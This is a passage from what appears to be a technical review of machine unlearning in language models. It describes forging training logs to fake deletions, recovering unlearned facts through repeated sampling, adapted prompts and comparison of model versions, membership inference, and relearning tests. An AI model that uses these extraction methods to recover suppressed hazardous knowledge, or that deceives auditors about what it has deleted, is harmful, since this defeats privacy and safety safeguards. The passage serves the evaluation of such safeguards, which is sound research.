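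Yoon and colleagues reply that such goals are worthwhile but depend on someone's choice of what a model should or shouldn't say, whereas a list of records is objective. This is a good argument against calling a refusal unlearning. It is weaker against Deeb and Roger, because their condition concerns the weights and changing outputs alone can't satisfy it. Lists of records also involve judgement, because someone has to decide which pictures belong on them, as in the Spiderman example.

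Yoon and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models by saying that researchers should then either use a substitute and say so, or claim less. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each comes with suitable evidence. This compromise seems workable, but it needs another term for removing knowledge from the weights, which neither of those covers.

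The choice of target also depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Deeb and Roger want removal for harmful knowledge too, because users can get around a model's refusals.

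## Why a claim of unlearning is hard to check

Claiming that a model has unlearned Oda Brennick's obituary means claiming that it now resembles a model never exposed to the obituary. The direct check is to train such a model and compare the two. But a developer who had the resources to do that could release the never-exposed model instead and would not need unlearning.

Never-exposed models vary from run to run, so a tester needs to compare the unlearned model with several of them to know how much variation is normal. If five never-exposed models give the year 1931 a probability of between 1% and 4%, then 3% from an unlearned model is within the normal range, but 12% is suspicious. A tester who had only the 1% model couldn't tell whether 3% was too high.

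### The same weights with and without a record

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting an unlearned model's weights, which would avoid retraining, can't by itself prove deletion, because training can reach the same weights with and without the deleted record.

A developer can claim to have unlearned an example without changing the model, because a training step uses the average gradient over a batch and different batches can have the same average gradient. Suppose a learner estimates the average of a stream of numbers by taking two at a time and moving its estimate towards their mean. The batches (4, 6) and (3, 7) produce the same step. If someone asks the developer to delete the 6, the developer can leave the model alone and claim that the batch was (3, 7).

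Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They consider a developer who keeps a training log, with the weights before each step and the batch that the step used. An auditor repeats each step and accepts the log if

‖w_{t+1} − g(w_t, B_t)‖ ≤ ε

for every step t. Here w_t stands for the weights before the step, B_t for the batch, and g for the training procedure. The tolerance ε is necessary because graphics processors often don't repeat a calculation exactly. To forge a deletion, the developer replaces every batch that contained the record with one that doesn't contain it but produces nearly the same step. The log then shows a training run without the record, although the model hasn't changed.

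Large batches make forging easier, because the variance of an average over b random examples is proportional to 1/b. Thudi and colleagues prove that as batches grow, the probability that one dataset can replace another from the same source approaches 1. They also forged steps for a small handwritten-digit classifier by drawing many random batches without the deleted image and keeping the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶.

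Whether that is small enough depends on how much honest repetitions of the same training steps differ. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this by recomputing the training steps of four small networks. For the digit classifier, repetitions differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and by up to 10⁻⁶ on a different one. They then ran the forging attacks. When a forgery replaced a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two of the three number formats tested, and about 100 times in the third, bfloat16. An auditor who has the log and has measured the honest error can therefore detect these forgeries.

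The auditor's advantage is smaller when the developer has to replace only one example in a large batch, as is usual after a single deletion request. In that case, the forgery's error ranged from close to the honest error to nearly 100,000 times as large. It was smallest when the network already had a low loss on the example, because such an example contributes little to the average gradient. But a developer has to forge every step that used the record, including early ones, when the loss is usually high.

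A stricter auditor could reject any error. Suliman and colleagues found that repeated runs matched exactly on the same processor with certain speed optimizations switched off, but they consider this too much to demand in general because the original hardware may not be available.

The usual definition of approximate unlearning compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce, and ordinary training draws its batches at random. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that randomly drawn examples will almost never reproduce a given training step, so forging has to be deliberate. Thudi and colleagues therefore go too far when they also conclude that approximate unlearning is ill-defined because an unchanged model could count as unlearned. But someone who has only the final weights still can't tell which of two possible histories produced them.

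Thudi and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the procedure. One way is to use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this idea to unlearning and claims to resist two known forging methods. Such a proof suits exact methods, where following the procedure guarantees deletion. It is much less useful for NPO, because proving that the developer ran NPO correctly would not show that it removed anything.

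### The order of training

A tester may have a never-exposed model for comparison. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that *local* unlearning methods, a large class that uses only gradients from the forget set, can't reliably match such a model. They define a match, which they call *retrain equivalence*, as an average squared difference between the two models' predictions of at most some small ε on a set of test inputs. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term are both local methods.

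Developers usually train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction following and safety training. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up with different weights, and local unlearning can magnify the difference. For example, if a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, and the only forget example has input 1 and target 0, the squared error is w² and its gradient is 2w. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 then multiplies w by 1.2 at every step. Two such models whose weights start at 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.62 apart after ten steps and 3.8 apart after twenty, so they can't both be close to the same never-exposed model.

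Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models that have more weights than they need to fit their data. If Δ₀ is the difference between two models' weights before unlearning, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and X contains the inputs of the k forget examples. In the one-weight example, M is 0.2. The difference in predictions on new data eventually grows exponentially.

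The linear theorem assumes the same target for a model trained on A and then B as for one trained on B and then A. One objection is that each should match a never-exposed model with the same order of training, so the two targets should differ. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments with language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in the same order, and the refusals came first, second, third or last. Without the refusals, the training sequence is the same in all four cases, so the four versions of each model have the same target.

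They then made each model unlearn the refusals and measured how far the average log probability of refusing had fallen after one pass through the forget set. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered it by 14.9 if the refusals had come first in training, but by 2.9 if they had come last. With NPO, the largest fall was 3.4 and the smallest 0.7. In 13 of the 15 combinations of five models and three unlearning methods, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. Side effects also depended on the order. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20 percentage points.

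In a smaller experiment, they taught a Llama model two phrasings of the same unwanted answer, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of them. That phrasing became less likely in all six training orders they tried, but the other became less likely in only two. A tester who checked only the phrasing in the forget set would have missed this difference.

These experiments compare unlearned models with one another, so they don't show how far any of them was from a never-exposed model. Never-exposed models also vary, and this normal variation might explain some of the spread between training orders, though it would less easily explain a consistent effect of recency.

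Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of the following properties when a model has trained in stages:

- It works without knowledge of the order of training.
- It uses only gradients from the forget set.
- It achieves retrain equivalence.

Developers can give up the second property by also using the retain set, as gradient difference and RMU do, although Yu and colleagues warn that the amount of retain data needed may become very large. They don't claim that their result covers these methods or ones like SISA that prepare for deletion during training. The result still means that a local method with a good published score on one model may fail on another with a different history, and people who download an open model often don't know its history.

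### What the benchmarks measure

Most published claims of unlearning rest on the model's answers. Three benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, are the most common basis for them.

TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers, written by GPT-4, about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then have it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers can therefore use little compute to produce a model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten, by fine-tuning a second copy of the pretrained model on only the other authors.

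TOFU's main score for forgetting, *forget quality*, uses that never-exposed model. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester computes a *truth ratio*:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

The tester adjusts the probabilities for answer length. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the wrong ones an average of 5%, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests it knows the answer. Ratios are typically higher for a model that was never exposed to the data. The tester compares the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 usually counts as success.

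A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and tests with few questions miss large differences. The gap between the distributions can reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05 in the 1% task, which has 40 questions, and about 10 points in the 10% task, which has 400. The test also compares the questions as a group, so a few answers that the model still knows perfectly may not affect the result.

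MUSE uses longer texts, namely BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model can continue the deleted text word for word, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether a membership test can still detect it. It also tests the model's general performance and how well a method handles large or repeated deletion requests.

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models learn this material in pretraining, so a model that never saw it is rarely available for comparison. Researchers instead look for accuracy near 25%, the expected score from guessing randomly among four options. This is only a rough substitute, because a model that never saw the hazardous material might still score above 25% by using general knowledge of biology to rule out options.

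All three benchmarks mainly test whether a model reveals information under particular conditions. The result can change with the answer format, and a model whose answers match those of a model never trained on the forget set may still relearn that set much faster than the other model learns it.

### Asking more than once

Testers usually ask each question once, in its original wording, and use *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at every step. Each of these practices can hide information that the model still contains.

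*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jang and colleagues in which paraphrasing or translating questions recovered a large fraction of the facts that models had apparently unlearned. Letting a model reason before it answers can also help it recall facts, though Calderon and colleagues found this for facts that nobody had tried to suppress. If a test allows only immediate answers, evaluators could mistake ordinary difficulty in recalling a fact for unlearning.

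Greedy decoding hides any answer that isn't the model's first choice. *Leak@k* (2025) therefore measures how leakage grows with repeated sampling. If each answer has a probability p of revealing the information, at least one of k independent answers reveals it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is 63%. *Leak@k* points out that once a model produces the first token of a sensitive answer, it often assigns much higher probability to the rest.

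Rybak and colleagues compared plain questions with repeated sampling and with prompts that a second language model kept adapting to the unlearned model's answers. They used the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% task and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method of questioning revealed the answer at least once, as judged by another language model. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the base model as a reference, and IdkDPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer.

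| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.3 | 60.0 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 18.8 | 36.3 |
| IdkDPO | 0.0 | 4.8 | 22.0 |
| RMU | 0.3 | 1.8 | 16.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.3 |

Testing with plain questions even ranks the methods in the wrong order. SimNPO appears to remove more than NPO on these questions, but repeated sampling recovers more than twice as many answers after SimNPO as after NPO.

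The last column may overstate how much information the models retained. The language model that adapted the prompts had access to the right answer, so it could have put hints into them. This would be *information injection*, in which the test itself supplies information about the forget set. The search could also try more than 4,000 prompts for each question, so some right answers could have come by chance.

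Luck matters most when an answer is easy to guess. If a never-exposed model names 1931 in 2% of its answers about Brennick, there is an 87% chance that the year will appear at least once in 100 answers. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of picking the right option at least once in ten attempts. Rybak and colleagues report success rates of up to 93% on 100 WMDP biology questions, but with only four options, a long search may find a prompt that happens to favour the right one. Testers can measure these effects by running the same search on a never-exposed model and counting only the unlearned model's successes above that baseline. This works on TOFU, but testers usually have no never-exposed model for WMDP.

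### Returning to what the model would have known

A model can stop giving an answer without returning to the state it would have been in had it never seen the data. Suppose again that Brennick's obituary misprinted her birth year as 1913, and that this made the base model answer 1913. A model never exposed to the obituary would answer 1931, the year given in the other documents. If an unlearned model answers 1870 or refuses to answer, it has stopped repeating the misprint, but unlearning hasn't undone the obituary's effect.

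Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025), in *RESTOR*, tested for this difference by checking whether a model has lost what the deleted documents taught it and whether it has recovered the knowledge it would have had without them. They found that some popular algorithms achieve the first but not the second, and that restricting unlearning to more specific targets can help.

This test catches models that pass by refusing to answer or giving nonsense. It works best when the deleted documents contradict other sources, because the right answer after unlearning then differs from both the deleted answer and a refusal. If the obituary was the only source for Brennick's birth year, there is no other answer to recover, and the never-exposed model would only guess. The test checks only outputs, so the weights could still contain the misprint even after a full recovery.

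### Exposed individuals behind a good average

Membership inference tests more directly whether a deleted record still affects a model. In the usual version, an attacker sees the unlearned model and a text, and must decide whether the developer unlearned that text or never trained on it. If the attacker does no better than guessing, the developer counts this as evidence that unlearning protects privacy.

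*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are usually too easy to pass. Many apply one rule to all examples and report the average success rate. Hayes and colleagues (2025) had already shown that unlearned models are more vulnerable to an attack calibrated separately for each example. To calibrate it, the attacker trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the developer's model. Some are trained on the example and then made to unlearn it, while the others are trained without it. The attacker then checks which group the developer's model resembles more.

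According to Naderloui and colleagues, even this attack underestimates the risk if the tester picks examples at random, because a model memorizes most examples only weakly. Their framework, RULI, therefore focuses on the examples likely to be most exposed. They measure the share of unlearned examples that the attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% of those the model never trained on. For a method based on gradient ascent, this share was at least 20% on two sets of small photographs and up to 54% for seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, compared with 1% for guessing.

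An attack's low average accuracy can hide this exposure, just as averages can hide the fading of single examples. If half the tested examples are unlearned and half are new, an attack that flags 20% of the unlearned ones and 1% of the new ones is right in only 59.5% of cases. But about 95% of the examples it flags were in the training data. People with unusual records may also be more likely to ask for deletion.

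RULI also separates privacy from *efficacy*, which is how closely unlearning reproduces the effect of retraining on each example. To measure efficacy, the tester tries to distinguish an unlearned model's output on an example from a retrained model's. An unlearned model's output on Brennick's obituary could give no sign that the model ever trained on it and still differ from a retrained model's output. Naderloui and colleagues found that most of the approximate methods they tested did not come close to retraining.

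The main limitation is compute, since the attacker has to train many shadow models and run unlearning on them. RULI's language tests used GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and similar tests of a large model would take a great deal of compute. Some of the most exposed examples were sequences the researchers had planted for the test, so the results describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

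### Comparing the models from before and after

Naderloui and colleagues assume that an attacker sees only the unlearned model. But anyone who downloaded an open model before the deletion can keep the old version, and users of a commercial service may have saved the old model's output probabilities. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these people can learn more about the deleted data from both versions than from the old one alone, even if the unlearning was exact.

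The unlearned model gives an attacker a baseline to compare with the base model. Suppose the base model completes the sentence about Brennick's birth with 1925 at 35% and 1931 at 30%, so its best guess is wrong. After deletion, 1925 stays at 35% but 1931 falls to 4%, which suggests that 1931 was the deleted answer. An attacker who had the retain set could train such a baseline independently, but few attackers do, whereas releasing the unlearned model gives everyone the baseline.

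Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on each of several datasets. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the pretrained models on the same data with a tenth removed. An attacker who knew the first half of each deleted passage, or the question for TOFU, tried to reproduce the rest exactly. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Data | Model | After only | Before only | Both versions |
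|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

On a set of invented patient records, the success rate was 0% with the new version, 14% with the old one and 21% with both.

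In the column for the unlearned model alone, the attacker recovers almost nothing, so retraining worked as intended. Most of what the attacker recovers from the Llama models was already available from the old version, and deletion makes the leak somewhat worse. For Phi-1.5 on the news articles and biology papers, deletion more than doubles the number of exact recoveries. This increase is largest when the base model has memorized the data moderately. It shrinks with longer training, because a model that has memorized a passage thoroughly will reproduce it on its own.

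Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding unrelated data during retraining, up to ten times the size of the forget set, reduced the leak only slightly and more than doubled the computation needed for training. Adding noise to every training step reduced the attacker's success to about what the attacker could achieve with the old version alone, but it also destroyed most of what the model had learned from the retain set.

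Approximate unlearning has the same problem. *TRACE* (2026) reports that someone with both sets of weights, but none of the deleted text, could reconstruct at least 90% of the tested TOFU samples word for word from Llama 2 7B. This held for each of the six approximate methods tested.

A developer who never releases weights or output probabilities can reduce this risk by destroying old versions. Developers of open models can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A claim that a record is safe after unlearning therefore has to specify which versions an attacker might have, and testing only the new model isn't enough to verify it.

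### What a failed attack rules out

If a tester can recover a deleted fact using only the unlearned model, its weights still carry that fact. The tester has to check that the test itself didn't supply the fact and that a model never trained on the fact wouldn't produce it just as often. Facts with long, arbitrary answers work best because a model wouldn't guess them. One such recovery shows that removal was incomplete, but it doesn't show how much else the weights still carry.

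Failure to recover anything is much weaker evidence. If a tester tries to recover 400 facts chosen at random from a large forget set and gets none, they can be 95% confident that the same attack would recover less than about 0.75% of the set. This limit doesn't apply to other attacks. In Rybak and colleagues' experiment, plain questions recovered none of 400 answers from the model unlearned with IdkDPO, but adapted prompts recovered 88. Neither result sets an upper limit on what someone could recover by training the model further.

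## Savings in relearning

When an unlearned model gives no answer, a tester can train it on the missing material and see how quickly its performance returns. Savings express the reduction in cost as a share of what the material cost to learn the first time:

savings = (first-learning cost − relearning cost) / first-learning cost

Savings can be measured in time, training steps or examples. If a model took 200 steps to learn Oda Brennick's birth year and takes 120 to relearn it, the savings are 40%. Savings of 100% mean there was nothing to relearn, and zero means the earlier learning made no difference. Negative savings mean that relearning took more time, steps or examples than the original learning did.

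### Ebbinghaus and the nonsense syllables

The measure comes from psychology. Hermann Ebbinghaus (1885), in *Memory*, wanted to study memories that had become too weak for a person to bring to mind. He memorized lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each list twice without a mistake. After a delay of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he relearned the lists to the same standard. He did this 163 times in 1879 and 1880, usually with eight lists at a time, and calculated the savings as a percentage:

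Q = 100D / (L − 85)

L is the time in seconds he first spent on the lists, and D is how many fewer seconds he spent relearning them. He subtracted 85 seconds from L because the error-free recitations took about that long and were not part of the learning. If the first session took 1,085 seconds and the second took 585, the savings are 50%. Without the subtraction, they would be 46%.

Ebbinghaus saved 58% of the work after 19 minutes, about a third after a day, a quarter after six days and a fifth after a month. He summarized the results in a formula for the savings b after t minutes:

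b = 100k / ((log t)^c + k), with k = 1.84 and c = 1.25

The logarithm is to base 10. The formula gives 30% after one day and 21% after 31 days, so most of the loss comes early.

He also found that relearning time depends on more than memory. He learned more slowly in the evening, so a list memorized in the morning and relearned that evening took extra time for a reason other than forgetting. He corrected for this, but considered the correction inexact. The same problem arises with neural networks, whose general ability to learn can also change between the first session and the second.

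### Memories that recognition misses

People often recognize something they can't recall. In 1978, the psychologist Thomas Nelson tested whether savings could detect memories too weak even for recognition. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes his method and repeats the test with a different design.

Participants learn pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 17–queen, and return weeks later for memory tests. The experimenter takes the pairs they have forgotten, leaves about half unchanged and shuffles the rest, so that 44–book and 96–chair might become 44–chair and 96–book. Participants have seen every number and noun before, so familiarity with the individual items should help equally with both kinds of pairs. Savings are how much better participants relearn the unchanged pairs than they learn the shuffled ones.

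Nelson found savings even for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognize. Groninger and Groninger suspected that his design favoured savings, because he had used recall both in the original learning and in measuring savings. They therefore had 35 students learn 20 pairs until the students could recognize each one. Two to four weeks later, the students studied their forgotten pairs once more, with some of the pairs shuffled. Of the pairs they had neither recalled nor recognized, the students then recalled 38% of the unchanged ones and 25% of the shuffled ones within eight seconds.

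This gap may overstate how much the old memory helped, because a number's old partner can interfere with learning its new one. But such interference would also mean that some memory of the old pair had survived.

### Savings in neural networks

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, brought the measure to neural networks. McCloskey and Cohen had just reported that a network trained on one set of sums forgot them almost at once when it trained on another. According to Ashley and colleagues, Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that the forgetting looked less severe when judged by relearning. A later paper, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, describes their method as timing how long a network takes to relearn data that new training has "erased". It adds that Hetherington proposed reducing the interference by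 first training the network on many similar items.

The simplest version of this test compares how quickly a network relearns material with how quickly it first learned it. But the network starts from random weights the first time, and by the second time its weights already encode something about the domain. If the material is a set of sums, the network may relearn them faster because it retains information about those sums or because it has become better at arithmetic in general.

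Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, found both kinds of improvement in one experiment. They trained an image network to answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object, adding one question at a time. After each addition, half of the training examples came from the new question and half from all the earlier ones. Training continued until the network answered every question with 95% accuracy on new pictures.

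The training needed to bring an old question back to 95% fell each time the network relearned it, roughly as a power law. Relearning generally took less training than first learning. The one exception was the first question, which took more training to relearn after training on the second question than it had taken to learn. Experiments with only two tasks, the usual design in this field, may therefore make forgetting look unusually severe.

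Each new question from the third onwards also took less training than the one before. Mixing questions about colour, shape and texture made little difference to most of these results, so Davidson and Mozer conclude that the network was mainly learning to process such pictures in general. Some of the apparent savings on old questions must come from this general skill. A better baseline would be how quickly the same network, at the same point in its training, learns a new question.

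In a further test, the researchers copied the network at each stage and trained the copy only on the next question. The more often the network had practised an old question, the more slowly the copy forgot it. Relearning therefore changes how durable the material is, so a tester running several relearning tests should start each one from a separate copy of the weights.

### Savings with two weights

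A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show how savings work and how they can mislead. The model's output is the product ab, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, each training step changes the weights to

a_new = a + 0.1(1 − ab)b

b_new = b + 0.1(1 − ab)a

Each weight therefore moves in proportion to the other. An untrained model starts at a = 0 and b = 0.1, so its output is 0. Training takes it close to a = 1 and b = 1, where the output is 1. A developer then suppresses the answer by setting a back to 0. The suppressed model also outputs 0, so its output doesn't show that it was trained.

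One step of further training raises the suppressed model's output to 0.1, because b is large and a moves quickly, but raises the untrained model's output to only 0.001. The suppressed model reaches 0.9 after 15 steps and the untrained model after 42, so the savings are (42 − 15)/42, or 64%.

This percentage depends on where the tester sets the finish line. At a target output of 0.5, the models take 6 and 31 steps, and the savings are 81%. It depends even more on the model chosen for comparison:

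| Untrained model's b | Steps to reach 0.9 | Savings of the suppressed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 15 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 8 | −88% |

The suppressed model is the same in every row. In the third row, the untrained model happens to start with the same weights as the suppressed one, so no test could distinguish them.

A model can also show savings on an answer it never learned. If the tester trains both models towards −1 instead of 1, a moves down instead of up, but each model takes the same number of steps as it did towards 1. The suppressed model reaches −0.9 in 15 steps and the untrained model in 42, so the savings are still 64%.

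Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the original target was 1 or −1. Training from the same starting point would have ended near a = 1 or a = −1, with the same b in both cases. Setting a to zero then leaves identical weights whichever way the coin fell. These weights carry no information about the toss, so they satisfy Deeb and Roger's condition for removal. The model still learns either answer in about a third of the time an untrained model needs, because the trained value of b speeds up learning. A savings test can therefore give a false positive for memory of the answer.

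### Relearn time as a test of unlearning

*Relearn time* is the amount of training an unlearned model needs to regain a chosen level of performance on the forget set, often the base model's. It was one of the first unlearning metrics to measure more than a model's current answers, and Golatkar and colleagues used it on image classifiers in 2020. If a model relearns the forget set almost immediately, it probably still contained much of that information.

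Whether a model relearns "almost at once" should be judged against how long a never-exposed model takes to learn the same data. If an unlearned model relearns the forget set in 50 steps and a never-exposed model learns it in 52, the savings are only 4%. If the never-exposed model needs 500 steps, the savings are 90%. The unlearned model's step count alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The count also changes with the step size, the batch size and the examples used, so both models must train under the same conditions.

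The amount of training a language model originally needed to learn a fact is rarely usable as the baseline. The model learned Brennick's birth year during a long pretraining run that also taught it English, and nobody can say how much of that training went toward the year. A randomly initialized network is also a poor baseline, because it would have to learn English before it could learn the year from the obituary. Compared with either baseline, almost any language model would show large savings on almost any text, including text it had never seen. A never-exposed model avoids this problem because it has the same general knowledge as the unlearned one.

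Even with this baseline, zero savings are weak evidence of removal. They show only that one training procedure made no use of any information left in the weights. Some methods also deliberately make a model slow to fine-tune, which lengthens its relearn time whether or not they remove any information.

### Same outputs, different relearning

Lee and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the outputs of a never-exposed model, then tested how fast it relearned. Many unlearning methods aim to match a never-exposed model's behaviour but can only approximate it, so in one respect this experiment gave unlearning the best possible conditions.

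They ran the experiment in two settings. In the language setting, the model had to forget Korean and keep English. The base model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of each language, while the never-exposed model trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million parameters. The base model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and word problems, mixed with ordinary English text. The never-exposed model trained on more English text in place of the multiplication and division.

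Lee and colleagues then used distillation, training student models to imitate a teacher, the never-exposed model. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. In each setting, they trained two students on text of both kinds, one starting from the base model's weights and the other from random weights. The loss approached zero for both, so both ended up behaving almost exactly like a model that had never learned Korean or multiplication.

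Next, they fine-tuned both students and the teacher on the forget set for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten step sizes for each model and kept the best relearning result at every point, because a badly chosen step size could hide savings. The student that started from the base model regained the skill much faster than the teacher, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the same speed as the teacher.

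Since the outputs were nearly identical beforehand, the difference must come from the weights. This is strong evidence that even a near-perfect match to a never-exposed model's outputs doesn't guarantee removal. Practical methods such as gradient difference match those outputs less closely and also start from the base model's weights.

The experiment doesn't completely separate memory from readiness to learn. The student that started from the base model had trained for longer, because it was pretrained before distillation and the other student was not. Some of the pretrained student's advantage could come from better general features. A stricter control would have been a third student that started from a model with just as much training but no Korean.

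### Unlearning before distillation

The random student had learned the teacher's behaviour without the base model's hidden abilities. In practice, developers don't have a teacher that was never exposed to the forget data, so Lee and colleagues tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could take its place. They applied gradient difference, RMU, or MaxEnt to the base model. MaxEnt trains the model to assign equal probability to every token when it reads forget text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized one of the same size.

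The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a never-exposed model. The amount of protection against relearning depended on how the teacher had been unlearned. In the arithmetic setting, MaxEnt had reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3% and left accuracy on addition and subtraction at 80%. With RMU, these accuracies were 6.8% and 62%, and distilling the resulting model gave less protection. A student can learn whatever its teacher's outputs still reveal, so the unlearning step has to suppress the skill thoroughly.

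Training a new model from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it. The developer first unlearns the skill, then changes every weight to

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

and finally distils the unlearned model into this damaged copy of itself. N is a set of random values like those a network has before training, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. The change has the same form as shrink and perturb. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting size. With both at 1, the copy is a fresh random network.

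To score the result, they compare performance on the forgotten skill after relearning:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_never-exposed − P_unlearned)

Suppose that after the same amount of relearning, the unlearned model gets 80% of multiplications right, the never-exposed model 20% and the UNDO model 35%. The robustness is then (35 − 80)/(20 − 80), or 0.75. Robustness compares performance after a fixed amount of training, whereas relearn time is the amount of training a model needs to reach a given performance.

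Robustness rose with α, and so did the amount of training needed to repair the damage. For Korean, the improvement was already noticeable at α = 0.2, but for arithmetic α had to be at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less than α. At α = 0.6, repairing the model took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language setting and 20% in the arithmetic one. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That figure counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, so the true saving is smaller.

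UNDO's larger practical advantage is that it needs far fewer labels. Retraining on filtered data requires someone to decide which parts of the whole pretraining corpus belong to the unwanted skill, while UNDO needs labels for only about 0.01% of the data. The unlearning step uses those labels, and the distillation uses unlabelled text. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

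The evidence from an ordinary pretrained model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, using the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about five points. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Larger values of α did more damage than distillation could repair. At 0.35, the MMLU score fell from 55% to 37%, and at 0.6 it fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they were able to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to train Gemma.

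These WMDP runs used α = 0.25 and no noise, so the damage step only multiplied every weight by 0.75, which removes no information on its own. If the hazardous knowledge was removed from the weights at all, distillation overwrote it. The runs also didn't include a Gemma model that had never been exposed to that knowledge, so the results show that UNDO slowed relearning but not whether any savings remained.

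### Three histories of one fact

Savings on a single fact could come from the fact itself or from familiarity with its parts, and a tester needs to know which. A model that learned Brennick's birth year has also seen her name, the number 1931 and questions about birth years, and any of these could speed up relearning. Zhou designed an experiment to separate these two sources, using the invented facts and the long stream of further training in which those facts faded and partly recovered.

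Each model learned facts under one of three histories, which Zhou calls LEARNED, CONTROL and WRONG. For the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium, the model trained on the following statements, each in five wordings:

| History | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| LEARNED | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| CONTROL | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
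| WRONG | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The CONTROL model is trained on the same name and the same answer as the LEARNED model, but never together. The WRONG model is also trained to name Myrorak's element, but with a different answer. The design resembles Nelson's shuffled pairs, except that Zhou could give the same fact every history by using separate copies of the same base model. Comparing each fact with itself cancels out differences in difficulty between facts.

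After the models had trained on the same 100 steps of other facts, Zhou retaught them 192 test facts. Each fact had its own relearning run, with a fresh optimizer, so no information could carry over in the optimizer's running averages. The model trained on two new statements of the fact and then answered differently worded questions about it. Zhou scored the answers by their log-odds,

L = log(p / (1 − p))

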